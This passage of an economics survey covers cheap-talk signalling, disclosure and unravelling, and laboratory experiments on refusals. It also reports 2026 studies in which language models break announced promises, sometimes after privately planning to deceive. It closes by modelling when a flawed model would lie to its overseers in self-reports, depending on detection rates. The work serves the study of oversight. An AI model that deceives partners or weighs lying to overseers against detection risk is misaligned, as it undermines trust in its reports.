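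Suppose that each type θ burns 2bθ and the receiver infers the type from the amount. A sender of type θ who burns the amount meant for θ′ loses

(θ′ − θ − b)² + 2bθ′.

This is smallest when θ′ = θ. Every type then burns a different amount, so the receiver learns the type exactly. At a bias of 0.1, the sender burns 0.1 on average and has an expected loss of 0.11, compared with about 0.041 in the two-interval equilibrium and 0.093 under babbling. Before learning the type, the sender would therefore prefer babbling to full revelation through burning.

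Free talk can be combined with burned money. In the two-interval equilibrium, types below 0.3 can keep sending their shared message while higher types reveal themselves by burning money. Type 0.3 loses 0.0625 if the receiver mistakes it for a lower type and chooses 0.15, but only 0.01 if she knows its type. It therefore burns the difference, 0.0525, and the amount burned rises with type to 0.1925 for type 1.

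Austen-Smith and Banks claimed that one could always add such a revealing group at the top without reducing the number of free messages. Kartik found that their proof overlooked how moving one boundary changes the receiver's actions on both sides of it. The claim holds under the regularity condition that the standard version satisfies. For example, with two free messages at a bias of 0.1, the boundaries could be 0.2 and 0.8, with only types above 0.8 burning money. Without the condition, Kartik can guarantee the revealing group only by giving up one free message, as in the example with a boundary at 0.3. Full revelation remains an equilibrium with or without the condition.

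Letting the sender burn a small amount of money adds little. If a type above 0.1 reveals itself exactly, the type 0.1 below it wants the action that the higher type gets, but its own equilibrium action is at least 0.05 lower. Copying the higher type would save it at least 0.05², or 0.0025. If the sender's budget for burning money is smaller than that, no type above 0.1 can reveal itself exactly. Kartik proves that as the budget shrinks to zero, every equilibrium approaches one with free talk alone. To single out the two-interval equilibrium in this way, he needs a strong refinement that also requires the receiver's beliefs to be monotonic. Standard refinements such as D1, a stricter relative of the intuitive criterion, eliminate little because burning money costs all types the same.

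### Evidence and the meaning of silence

Unravelling is the process by which disclosure spreads from the best type downwards until silence is revealing. Suppose a seller's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would estimate 0.5, so sellers above 0.5 would prove their quality. The estimate after silence would then fall to 0.25, so more sellers would disclose. This would continue until only the worst seller had nothing to gain from disclosure.

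The same reasoning works in the standard model with a bias of 0.1, where the sender wants to seem only a little higher. If the sender stays silent, the receiver chooses 0. Every type of sender then does at least as well by proving its type, which gives it a loss of 0.01, as by staying silent. The receiver's loss is zero, and the sender does better on average than with two intervals. Free evidence therefore helps both players, unlike burned money. Frechette (2017) reports an experiment in which senders were more informative and receivers more receptive when messages were verifiable.

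Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly or evidence may be missing. With a cost c, the seller at the cut-off x must be indifferent between x − c and the estimate after silence, x/2. The cut-off is therefore 2c, and at a cost of 0.1, the lowest fifth stay silent. If disclosure is free but a seller has no evidence with probability q, the buyer cannot tell an unlucky seller from one with something to hide. The cut-off x then has to equal the average quality of all silent sellers:

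x = [q/2 + (1 − q)x²/2] / [q + (1 − q)x], which gives x = √q / (1 + √q).

If a quarter of sellers lack evidence, the others hide theirs when it is among the worst third. Even if only one seller in a hundred lacks evidence, about 9 per cent of the others stay silent. An innocent explanation for silence made honesty possible with the carrier pigeon, but here it lets sellers hide bad news they would otherwise have to reveal.

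Unravelling also requires that some type prefer being identified to being grouped with the others. In Game 1, no type does, since each gets 30 from silence and only 20 from proof, so both stay silent even when evidence is available. In Game 2, type t gains by proving its type, and the receiver can then infer that a silent sender is type s. Farrell's test gives the same results for cheap-talk messages, because neither type in these games wants to pose as the other when the receiver would believe it.

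Evidence also changes the effect of a second listener. In *Lobbying with two audiences*, Koessler (2008) finds that when statements are certifiable, mutual discipline disappears and mutual subversion becomes possible, meaning full revelation in private but not in public. In the promotion story with the earlier payoffs, the manager can show the winner proof in private, and the other employee understands what the lack of proof means, so each can learn the truth without the other present.

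Now suppose the manager gains only 1 if the winner stays and loses 3 if the loser leaves. In private, the manager still shows the winner the proof, because that conversation on its own brings a gain. The loser hears nothing and leaves. In public, showing the proof would inform both employees and leave the manager with −2, so the manager doesn't show it. Both employees remain unsure and stay, and the manager gets 1. Koessler finds that in such cases the sender is always better off communicating in public.

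## What people do in cheap-talk experiments

To test a refinement in the laboratory, economists need a game in which the refinement selects one equilibrium and nothing else favours that equilibrium. Early experiments often lacked such a game. *Evolution of communication with partial common interest* (Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, 2001) compared several criteria, but in its games Farrell's test either chose the equilibrium that was better for both players or rejected every equilibrium, so the results could not show whether the test predicted anything. Lai and Lim designed Games 1 and 2 to avoid this problem.

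### Games 1 and 2 with and without a refusal

Lai and Lim recruited undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The first part of the study had 160 subjects, 40 in each of four treatments. Half were senders and half receivers for all 20 rounds, and the computer paired them at random within groups of ten. The type was s if a number X from 1 to 100 was above 50, and t otherwise. Senders could say "X is bigger than 50" or "X is smaller than or equal to 50", and in two treatments they could also say "I won't tell you". In each round, senders chose a message for each case before learning X, and receivers chose an action for every possible message. Subjects earned about US$10 for less than an hour.

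The table counts an outcome as fully revealing if the sender told the truth and the receiver gave the matching reply, C for type s or R for type t.

| | Game 1, two messages | Game 1, three messages | Game 2, two messages | Game 2, three messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes Farrell's test | both | babbling | full revelation | full revelation |
| Fully revealing outcomes | 66% | 21% | 55% | 39% |
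| Type s tells the truth | 85% | 45% | 86% | 38% |
| Type t tells the truth | 85% | 40% | 79% | 61% |
| Type s refuses | – | 45% | – | 58% |
| Type t refuses | – | 45% | – | 31% |
| Reply C to "my type is s" | 71% | 54% | 62% | 80% |
| Reply R to "my type is t" | 84% | 56% | 70% | 72% |
| Sender's average payoff | 19.75 | 19.48 | 21.92 | 22.54 |
| Receiver's average payoff | 24.96 | 19.29 | 23.66 | 22.94 |

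In theory, full revelation should break down in Game 1 once the sender can refuse, and it fell from 66 to 21 per cent. The reported p-value of 0.015 is about as low as it can be with four independent groups per treatment. In Game 2, the option to refuse should make no difference. Full revelation fell from 55 to 39 per cent, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.2), but with so few groups a real effect of this size could easily go undetected. When Lai and Lim ignore the words and count only whether the receiver's action suited the sender's type, the fall is only from 55 to 51 per cent, which is more reassuring for the theory.

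The two treatments with three messages give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the sender's payoff from L. Full revelation was more common in Game 2, where it passes Farrell's test, than in Game 1, where it fails (39 against 21 per cent, p = 0.041).

With two messages, full revelation is the only outcome that passes the test in Game 2, while babbling also passes in Game 1. Yet subjects reached full revelation more often in Game 1, a comparison that Lai and Lim do not test. The test therefore predicted the effect of a new message better than it predicted how often people would tell the truth. Lai and Lim claim only that it predicts the effect of a new message, and they point out that even if senders and receivers each followed the equilibrium 70 per cent of the time, only 49 per cent of outcomes would be fully revealing.

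The fall in Game 1 also counts against communication-proofness as a prediction of behaviour, because that criterion keeps both outcomes whether or not the sender can refuse. According to Lai and Lim, announcement-proofness, Rabin's concept and the Average Credible Deviation Criterion all give the same result here as Farrell's test. The experiment therefore supports the general idea of a credible neologism but cannot distinguish between these four versions.

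### Who refused and whom receivers believed

In Game 1, both types of sender gain if the receiver takes a refusal literally, and the two types refused equally often. In Game 2, only type s senders gain, and they refused almost twice as often as type t senders. Type t senders should not have refused at all, since they get 10 from L and should get 20 from an honest answer. The senders' plans explain most of these refusals, since 29 per cent of plans were to refuse whatever the type, and 31 per cent of type t senders refused.

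These senders made refusing worthwhile for type s. If the types are equally common, a refusal came from type s with probability 0.58/(0.58 + 0.31), or about 0.65. C is the better reply only when this probability exceeds 2/3, so L was still the best reply, though only just. Receivers chose L 55 per cent of the time, and type s got 50 when they did. If type t had refused 28 per cent of the time instead of 31, C would have been the better reply. A refusal that is not credible in theory can work in practice if enough people use it against their own interest.

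The option to refuse also changed how receivers treated the other two messages. In Game 2, the share of receivers who replied to "my type is s" with C rose from 62 to 80 per cent. Lai and Lim suggest that receivers trusted an open claim to be s more because they understood that a type s sender hoping for L would now refuse. Judging by the message frequencies, the share of such claims that were true rose only slightly, from about 80 to 83 per cent.

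In Game 1, receivers became too suspicious. With three messages, about 75 per cent of claims to be s and 80 per cent of claims to be t were still true, so C and R were still the best replies. Receivers chose them only a little more than half the time. They would have averaged about 22 if they had always chosen the best reply to each message. They averaged 19.29, less than the 20 they could have had by choosing L every time.

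Senders did not benefit from this suspicion. Babbling would have given them 30 each in Game 1, but they averaged 19.48, slightly less than when they could not refuse. The main reason was that receivers chose R for 34 per cent of type s senders, who then got nothing. Some of these choices may have been mistakes that made little difference to the receivers. A receiver who hears a refusal and thinks both types equally likely expects 19 from R and 20 from L, so choosing R lowers the receiver's average payoff by one point but a type s sender's payoff by 30. Adding the refusal disrupted full revelation as predicted, but the players did not settle into babbling within 20 rounds.

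Lai and Lim also paid senders for correctly predicting the receiver's reply. In Game 1 with three messages, senders who said "my type is s" expected L 54 per cent of the time, and those who said "my type is t" expected it 41 per cent of the time. A sender who expects L whatever message they send has no reason to prefer the truth to a lie. Lai and Lim infer that some people tell the truth even when they expect the same payoff from lying. Farrell's test needs an assumption like this to predict that senders will use messages literally.

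A stronger dislike of lying could explain some of the results without any refinement. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2009) found that senders in a game with two types and two messages told the truth less often once they could also stay silent. People who dislike both lying and revealing their type can avoid both by refusing to answer, which could explain why honest answers became less common in both of the games here. A dislike of lying does not explain why type t refused less in Game 2 than in Game 1, or predict what receivers do. Lai and Lim therefore treat it as a complement to Farrell's test.

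### A new symbol after twenty rounds

In these treatments, the refusal was available from the first round, so subjects had no established practice for it to interrupt. Lai and Lim ran three more treatments, with 132 subjects, in which a new message appeared halfway through. Groups of two senders and two receivers played 40 rounds. At first the senders had only the symbols "$" and "%", which had no agreed meaning.

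The philosopher David Lewis identified three ways people come to share a signalling code: they can agree on one, notice that one stands out, or follow precedent. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission*, point out that an experimenter can vary each one. Subjects who start with meaningless symbols and cannot discuss them have to rely mainly on precedent. Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle showed in 1998 that subjects can develop a code this way when they have the same interests. In their experiment with two types and two symbols, the symbols acquired distinct meanings, and limiting the number of messages helped subjects reach a shared code sooner.

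Codes also emerged in Games 1 and 2, though less reliably. Lai and Lim counted a group as having a code if each symbol indicated a different type, with at least 60 per cent accuracy for one symbol and 70 per cent for the other. By this standard, 22 of the 33 groups had a code after 20 rounds. In 19 of them, "%" meant type s, the higher numbers, and "$" meant type t. The experimenters randomised the order of the symbols on the screen and in the instructions, but they suspect that subjects followed the order on the keyboard, where "$" comes before "%".

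After round 20, senders in two of the treatments could also use "&", which should come to mean "either type" in Game 1 only.

| | Game 1, "&" added | Game 2, "&" added | Game 1, "my type is s" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Groups with a code after round 20 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Of these, new message came to mean "either type" | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Use of the new message, all groups | 47% | 25% | 36% |
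| Action suited the type, rounds 1–20 | 49% | 53% | 51% |
| Action suited the type, rounds 21–40 | 45% | 56% | 56% |

In one Game 1 group, before "&" was available, all "$" messages came from type t, and 87 per cent of "%" messages came from type s. Once "&" was available, senders used it in 49 per cent of rounds, and 55 per cent of those messages came from type s. The share of rounds in which the receiver's action suited the sender's type fell from 70 to 55 per cent. In one Game 2 group, that share rose from 85 to 95 per cent.

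The new message took on the disruptive meaning in half of the Game 1 groups with a code and in 11 per cent of those in Game 2. This fits the theory, but the samples are very small. If the true rate were the same in both games, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would occur about 14 per cent of the time. The changes in how often actions suited the type are also small and not significant. The clearest result is that senders in Game 1 used "&" nearly twice as often as those in Game 2 (p < 0.01).

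Subjects might have used the new message because the experimenters had just drawn attention to it, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. Such an effect should appear in both games, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them. As a further control, the third treatment gave senders in Game 1 the message "my type is s", which only repeats what one of the symbols already conveys. If adding any message were enough to upset the code, this one should have upset it too. Senders used it 36 per cent of the time, but the message kept its literal meaning in all seven groups with a code.

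This control shows that people can adopt a redundant message without harm. But the message's wording fixed its meaning from the start, so the control cannot show what happens when people try a new symbol just because it is new. Game 2 is the better comparison for that, because "&" was just as new and meaningless there.

### When every equilibrium has a credible deviation

Games 1 and 2 each have an equilibrium that passes Farrell's test. De Groot Ruiz and colleagues experimented with games where the existing tests do not select an equilibrium. They report that credible deviations still make an equilibrium less stable when no equilibrium is free of them, and that stability declines gradually as the deviations become larger and more frequent. Their Average Credible Deviation Criterion predicts this gradual decline, whereas a pass-or-fail test does not distinguish a slight flaw from a serious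 one.

According to Lai and Lim's summary of the same experiment, Farrell's test does well when it selects a single equilibrium, which the newer criterion also selects. When Farrell's test does not single one out, they report that the equilibrium favoured by the newer criterion does best. An earlier version of the study, *An Experimental Study of Credible Deviations and ACDC* (de Groot Ruiz, Offerman and Onderstal, 2011), also reports that senders conveyed less information as their bargaining power fell relative to the receiver's. It uses a "neologism dynamic", which treats deviations as steps in a process, to describe how play changed over time.

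The criterion also fits the older experiments to which de Groot Ruiz and colleagues applied it, but the new experiment is stronger evidence because the older results already existed when they did so. It is less clear what a measure of an equilibrium's stability should predict when play never converges, as in Game 1 with the refusal.

According to Lai and Lim, Sopher and Zapater (2000) found experimental support for Rabin's concept. Four years earlier, Farrell and Rabin had called the evidence mixed.

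### More truth than equilibrium allows

A rival account of these experiments starts from the finding that senders reveal more than theory predicts even when no new message is added. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested a version of the Crawford–Sobel model with few types, messages and actions. They varied the difference between the players' preferences so that the most informative equilibrium ranged from full revelation to babbling. As the theory predicts, subjects communicated less when their interests were further apart, and their average payoffs were close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But senders' messages consistently revealed more than that equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more, a pattern economists call overcommunication.

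Cai and Wang attribute it to limits on people's reasoning. In one of the models they use, quantal response equilibrium, people choose better options more often but still make mistakes, especially when a mistake loses them little. This would fit a receiver in Game 1 who answers a refusal with R and loses only one point on average.

Another approach, level-k reasoning, sorts people by how many steps ahead they think. In a common version, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes every message. A level-1 sender chooses the message that gives the sender the best result if the receiver believes everything, a level-1 receiver gives the best reply to a level-1 sender, and so on. Kawagoe and Takizawa compared level-k models with refinements in their own cheap-talk games and concluded that level-k fitted the data better.

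Lai and Lim observed similar honesty in Game 1 with two messages. They do not consider the 66 per cent rate of full revelation overcommunication, because full revelation trivially passes Farrell's test when every message is used. The same argument would not apply to Cai and Wang's results, because their subjects revealed more than any equilibrium allows.

The two-message games cannot distinguish the two accounts, because level-k also predicts honesty there. Neither type gains from a lie that the receiver believes, so senders at every level tell the truth, and receivers at every level believe them. The accounts also agree on much of what should happen when a refusal becomes available. In Game 1, a level-1 sender of either type refuses, to get 30. In Game 2, a level-1 sender refuses as type s, to get 50, but tells the truth as type t. A level-1 receiver in Game 2 expects this and answers a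 refusal with C, so a level-2 sender of type s no longer gains from refusing. These are essentially the steps of Farrell's argument, except that some players stop early.

Stopping early would explain why type s still got the reply L after a refusal in Game 2. But this version of level-k leaves other results unexplained. It predicts that every receiver in Game 2 with two messages will believe both claims, but only 58 per cent of receivers' plans were consistent with this. In Game 1 with three messages, it predicts that only level-0 senders will tell the truth, which would imply that a large share of the subjects did no strategic thinking. Lai and Lim report that a commonly used level-k model has trouble with the same two treatments. They also say that few versions of the model predict different behaviour in Games 1 and 2 when the available messages are the same, although the version described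 here does.

People may also overcommunicate because they care about honesty. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) compared this explanation with strategic reasoning in an experiment in which teams made the decisions. The vast majority of truthful messages in strategic situations were best replies to the senders' beliefs about their opponents, which suggests that most truthful senders were not sacrificing money for honesty. They may still have cared about it. Many senders in Game 1 expected every message to get the same response, and with that belief any message, including the truth, is a best reply.

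### Few types, short games and fixed menus

With only two types, the sender can describe every group of types with three short messages. A sender whose type lies on a continuous scale would have to find the exact cut-off that makes a new claim credible, such as "my type is below 0.2" in the standard model with a bias of 0.1. The results for Games 1 and 2 do not show that people can do this. Blume, Lai and Lim also note that it is less obvious how people would use even a rich set of meaningful messages when interests conflict along a scale.

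Additional senders can also contribute more when there are more types. In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested a game with two yes-or-no facts and two senders, each with reason to be honest about a different fact. Receivers learned more from two senders than from one, but how much they learned depended on the number of available messages and on whether a sender's interests matched the receiver's on each fact. The design does not show what happens when both senders have reason to mislead the receiver about the same fact.

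Twenty rounds may also be too few for players to reach an equilibrium. Lai and Lim saw no notable trend in the treatments with literal messages, so they cannot say whether Game 1 would eventually have settled into babbling. In the treatments with symbols, a third of the groups had no clear code for the new message to disrupt when it arrived.

The experimenters also chose all the available messages. Senders could refuse, but could not give a reason or promise to explain later, and receivers could not ask follow-up questions. No treatment let people first settle into telling the truth in plain words and then unexpectedly offered them a plain refusal. Refusals in plain words were available from the start, and the messages introduced later were either meaningless symbols or statements that added nothing.

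## How language models behave as senders

Experimenters can have a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play a game by describing the game in a prompt and treating the model's reply as a message or an action. Four studies from 2026 did this in games with free messages. In one, the model had private information, as the sender does in Games 1 and 2. In the other three, players announced what they were going to do. Farrell's test does not apply to such announcements, but we can still ask whether they are self-committing.

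### Advisers with a known bias

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) used the Crawford–Sobel model with evenly spread types and squared losses. The basic prompt gave the language model its type, the bias and both players' payoff formulas, and requested one short message. A second version instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stated that accurate and honest communication was important. Each model sent a message for each of the same 200 types at five levels of bias.

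The researchers' preregistered plan covered four models and 12,000 messages. They then added two more prompts and four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, for a total of 39,569 messages. The receiver was a decoder, a statistical program that estimated the average type behind each message. The main measure runs from 0, if messages carry no information about the type, to 1, if they reveal it fully.

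| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full revelation | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The last column covers the three original prompts and leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, because 16.4 per cent of its messages broke the required format. As the theory predicts, the models conveyed less information as the bias grew, but they always conveyed far more than any equilibrium allows. People also overcommunicate in such games. Telling a model to maximise its payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

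The models mostly reported their type plus the bias, θ + b. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. This is the best message for a sender who expects the receiver to take the number literally, so the models look like level-1 senders. It is not an equilibrium, because a receiver who expects this will subtract the bias.

These messages may not be lies. If a sender of type 0.5 with a bias of 0.12 says "0.62", it may be misreporting its type or openly asking for the action it wants. The paper measured how much a receiver could learn from the messages, which is the same in either case.

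### What the decoder concealed

One of the added prompts included the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. The reasoning models could often work out the rest of the equilibrium from this. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 per cent. The four other models almost never did.

The original analysis missed this because its decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from those numbers to the types. That worked when every message was a plain number. But the hint led models to mix answers such as "Interval 7" with ones such as "the state is in [0.51, 0.74]", and the decoder treated 7 and 0.51 as points on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated intervals from the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80 per cent of its messages, yet the original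 analysis scored its information at 0.170 and found only two intervals. A decoder that handled each kind of message separately gave 0.540 and six intervals.

Two other choices could have reversed the findings. A decoder that represented messages only by their general meaning could not recover numerical values, so nearly full revelation looked like babbling. The original method for counting intervals also penalized each additional interval so heavily that it could never find more than two. Hasani Balyani and colleagues reported both problems and added a check that searches the text for a correct interval without estimating anything. The figures for Gemini and GPT-5.5 come from that check, so they do not depend on any decoder.

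The study's main weakness is its receiver, a decoder that the researchers fitted to each model's messages after the model had sent them. If a model always adds a bias of 0.12, the decoder subtracts it and the sender loses 0.0144, compared with 0.0496 in the two-interval equilibrium. The researchers therefore argue that revealing everything also gave the sender the better payoff. But this compares two complete strategies, each with its own decoder. Against a receiver who always subtracts 0.12, a sender who added 0.24 would get exactly the action it wanted. The models never met a receiver whose habits they could learn and exploit, so their openness is weak evidence of how they would treat one.

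### Promises that the models did not make

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, studied announcements of intended actions. They put nine models into six well-known games, including a public goods game and a dinner whose guests split the bill equally. The prompt explained the rules, told the model what it and the others had announced, and asked for its actual action. The groups had three to five players, but only one was a model, and the researchers made up the others' announcements. They asked each question five times and counted the most common answer. (They give 1,347 scenarios per model in one place and about 756 in another.)

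On average, the models' actions differed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The models broke their promises 72.9 per cent of the time when doing so would benefit the model without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when it would benefit the model at the group's expense. These classifications of benefit and harm assume that everyone else keeps their word.

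The study's main weakness is that the researchers also assigned the model's own announcement, so the model never chose to promise anything. This affects how to interpret the headline figure. Suppose a player ignores its announcement, and each possible announcement is equally likely, as the smaller scenario count suggests. The player will break its promise half the time in the three games with two actions and five-sixths of the time in the three games with six actions. The average is 66.7 per cent, the same as GPT-5-mini's rate. Most of the other models broke their assigned promises less often, so the announcements seem to have influenced them somewhat, either because the models were honest or because the prompt suggested an action to repeat.

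A second model, GPT-5.1, judged the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, it found little or no awareness of breaking a promise in the majority of cases. This result is less surprising when the promise was only a line in the prompt.

### Promises over ten rounds

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, let models write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds, with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick as players. In each round, a model privately planned its action and its announcement, spoke publicly in turn, and then acted. Afterwards it rated how much it trusted the others. Each of the 126 combinations of game and group was run 20 times, giving about 126,000 observations of one player in one round.

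The measure was again how often the action differed from the announcement. In groups made up of a single model, the rate depended heavily on the game:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

Self-commitment helps explain the difference between the first and last rows. When five diners split the bill, the expensive dish is worth 3.8 more to a diner than the cheap one, whatever the others order, so promising to order the cheap dish gives the speaker no reason to do it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the weakest-link game, effort is costly and the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. A player who promises high effort and expects the others to match it does best by keeping the promise. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every such promise,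 and its groups earned the maximum of 5 each.

Models that often break their promises can behave in opposite ways. When splitting the bill, GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so everyone earned 2. Llama 4 Maverick usually did the reverse, so everyone earned about 3. Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word every time in the first round but only 6 per cent of the time in the second. It kept ordering the expensive dish but began announcing it, so its payoffs stayed at about 2.

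When different models played together, those that responded to others' announcements could do badly. A single Llama player that spoke first among four Claude players earned 0.02 per round on average, while the Claude players earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments and the others did not. The gap was much smaller in most of the other games.

They also report that models had usually planned their broken promises. When GPT-5.2 and Llama split the bill, more than 90 per cent of the broken promises matched a private plan to say one thing and do another. This is the weakest part of the evidence. The researchers asked separately what the model would do and what it would say, which hints that the two might differ. They then included the model's plan in later prompts, so following it need not reflect a lasting intention. They also acknowledge that a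 written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action.

### Adding a message stage

Only Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran the same games with and without messages. They used four small open models (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2) and four games with two players and two actions, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The prompts showed the payoffs but not the games' usual names, and presented each game in one of six settings, such as business or international relations. Each of 19,200 pairs played ten rounds. In half of the pairs, each player sent the other a one-sentence message before every action.

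Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, 71 showed a statistically significant fall in these changes and five a significant rise. With messages, players also settled more often on action A, which is the cooperative action in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, the share of A rose from 59 to 82 per cent, and the average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74.

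The messages' credibility is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In theory, a promise to cooperate should carry more weight in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, but the share of action A rose less in the stag hunt, from 71 to 89 per cent, though it also had less room to rise. As a control, the researchers replaced the latest message with unrelated sentences about the sky and the grass. In Falcon, these sentences steadied the predicted choices about as much as a real message did. In Qwen, they had more than half the effect of a real message, but made its choices less steady when the prompt attributed them to the other player.

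The baseline for comparison is also unusual. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of Qwen players switched actions after every round, even in a game where action A was always better. Lorè and colleagues note that this could come from a tendency not to repeat the latest output. Messages may therefore have corrected a tendency of small models instead of helping players coordinate. The study measures only whether players stick to an action, so it doesn't show whether their messages were true.

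### An experiment that would test a refinement

None of the four studies tests a refinement directly, and three of them do not compare play with and without the channel.

| Study | Messages about | Who chose the messages | Comparison without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | private information | the model | calculated only |
| Shi and colleagues, one round | intended actions | the researchers | none |
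| Shi and colleagues, ten rounds | intended actions | the model | none |
| Lorè and colleagues | intended actions | the model | yes |

The study of advisers comes closest, since its senders have private information. But Farrell's test rejects every equilibrium at the positive biases the study used, so it doesn't predict which of them will last. The models could also write anything from the start, so the study had no new message to add.

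Games 1 and 2 avoid both problems. Models would play one of the games for 40 rounds, with a new partner each time so that no sender could build a reputation. For the first 20 rounds, senders could say only "my type is s" or "my type is t". From round 21 they could also say "I won't tell you my type". The human experiments never tried this with plain words. If the players had settled into telling the truth by then, the main explanations would predict different reactions:

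| Explanation | Game 1, type s | Game 1, type t | Game 2, type s | Game 2, type t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell's test | refuses | refuses | gains nothing by refusing | tells the truth |
| Communication-proofness | tells the truth | tells the truth | tells the truth | tells the truth |
| Level-1 reasoning | refuses | refuses | refuses | tells the truth |
| Attraction to anything new | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

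The comparison is clearest for type t, because the only difference it faces between the games is the payoff from L, which is 30 in Game 1 and 10 in Game 2. If type t refuses much more often in Game 1, neither novelty nor a general tendency to refuse can explain the difference.

The experiment would need at least two control groups. One would keep the original two messages, in case honesty declines over time anyway. The other would get a redundant third message, such as "my type is definitely s", in case any change to the menu disrupts play. Another version could use receivers that follow fixed rules, with some answering a refusal with L and others with C. This would show whether senders respond to the payoff they get from refusing.

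With ten players per group and 20 groups per game, the main treatment would take 16,000 decisions per model. That is well within the scale of existing studies, and 20 groups is five times as many as Lai and Lim had in each treatment. The experiment would still need several different models, because groups of copies of one model show only how that model behaves.

### What such games can show about models

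A model may recognise the game from its training data. The formula for the intervals in the Crawford–Sobel model is standard, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues think it was very likely in that data. They tried to check by telling models to use two more intervals than the most informative equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave a correct equilibrium interval in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, compared with at most 2 per cent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been reproducing a familiar pattern in its earlier correct answers. Games 1 and 2 have also been published, so a test should change their numbers and setting while keeping the order of the payoffs.

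Models may also not be acting on the stated payoffs. Lai and Lim paid their subjects, whereas a model only reads that an outcome is worth 20 or 30. Qwen kept abandoning an action that was always better, and Llama ordered the cheap dish although the expensive one would have earned it more in any given round. When a model does pursue the payoffs, it may just be following instructions. Both studies of promises told models to maximise their payout but not to keep their word, so the results cannot show how much weight a model would give to honesty without the instruction to maximise.

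Training for honesty acts like a lying cost, but nobody knows how large that cost is. In the earlier example based on Kartik's model, a sender who expected the receiver to correct for exaggeration added about b/k over most of the scale, where k measures the cost of lying. If the models reasoned this way, adding exactly b would imply that k is 1. But a sender who expects the receiver to take the message literally adds b/(1 + k), so adding exactly b would imply that k is zero. Estimating k from the messages therefore requires evidence of what the model expects from the receiver.

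Refusing to answer in Games 1 and 2 avoids this penalty, but training may also make a model more or less willing to withhold an answer. One could measure this tendency in a version where the receiver always chooses L. The message then doesn't affect the sender's payoff, so any preference for telling the truth or refusing must come from something else.

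## Judging a model's self-reports when a channel is added

A language model's self-reports are its statements about its own knowledge, reasoning, conduct, aims or states. Developers have begun to open new channels for these reports. For example, a model may write a separate confession after its answer, be interviewed after a task, or reason in text that a monitor can read. The overseers who read these reports are in the position of the receiver in a cheap-talk game.

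The tests for cheap talk suggest a procedure for anyone about to open such a channel:

1. Name the fact that the report is about, and sort models into types by what they know about it. A model that made a mistake without noticing belongs with the models that made none, because it will say the same thing.
2. List who reads the report, such as a grader in training, a safety team, customers or other models.
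3. Write down what each reader will do after each possible statement, including a refusal to answer. Go by what readers will want to do once they have read it, whatever they promised beforehand.
4. Write down what training rewards, both in the report and in the work it describes.
5. For each statement, ask as in Farrell's test whether only the types it describes would want to make it if the readers believed it.
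6. If readers can ask again, repeat the exercise after each answer.

### A worked example

The numbers here are only an illustration. A model is either sound or flawed and knows which, and its overseers ask. A model that passes as sound gains 10, and a flawed model that admits its flaw gets 0. A flawed model that lies passes and keeps the 10, but with probability p the overseers later detect the lie, which costs it 40. On average, lying is worth

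10 − 40p.

At a detection rate of 0.2 this is 2, so the flawed model lies. At 0.3 it is −2, so the model tells the truth. The switch comes at 0.25. (If detection also took back the 10, lying would be worth 10 − 50p and the switch would come at 0.2.)

A small change in the detection rate can therefore greatly change how many flawed models overseers identify. Of 100 flawed models, they identify 20 at the lower rate, all by catching them in a lie, and all 100 at the higher rate, because every one reports its flaw. The checks must also rarely accuse sound models. If they wrongly accuse a sound model with probability q, its honest claim is worth 10 − 40q, so it too does better by calling itself flawed once q exceeds 0.25.

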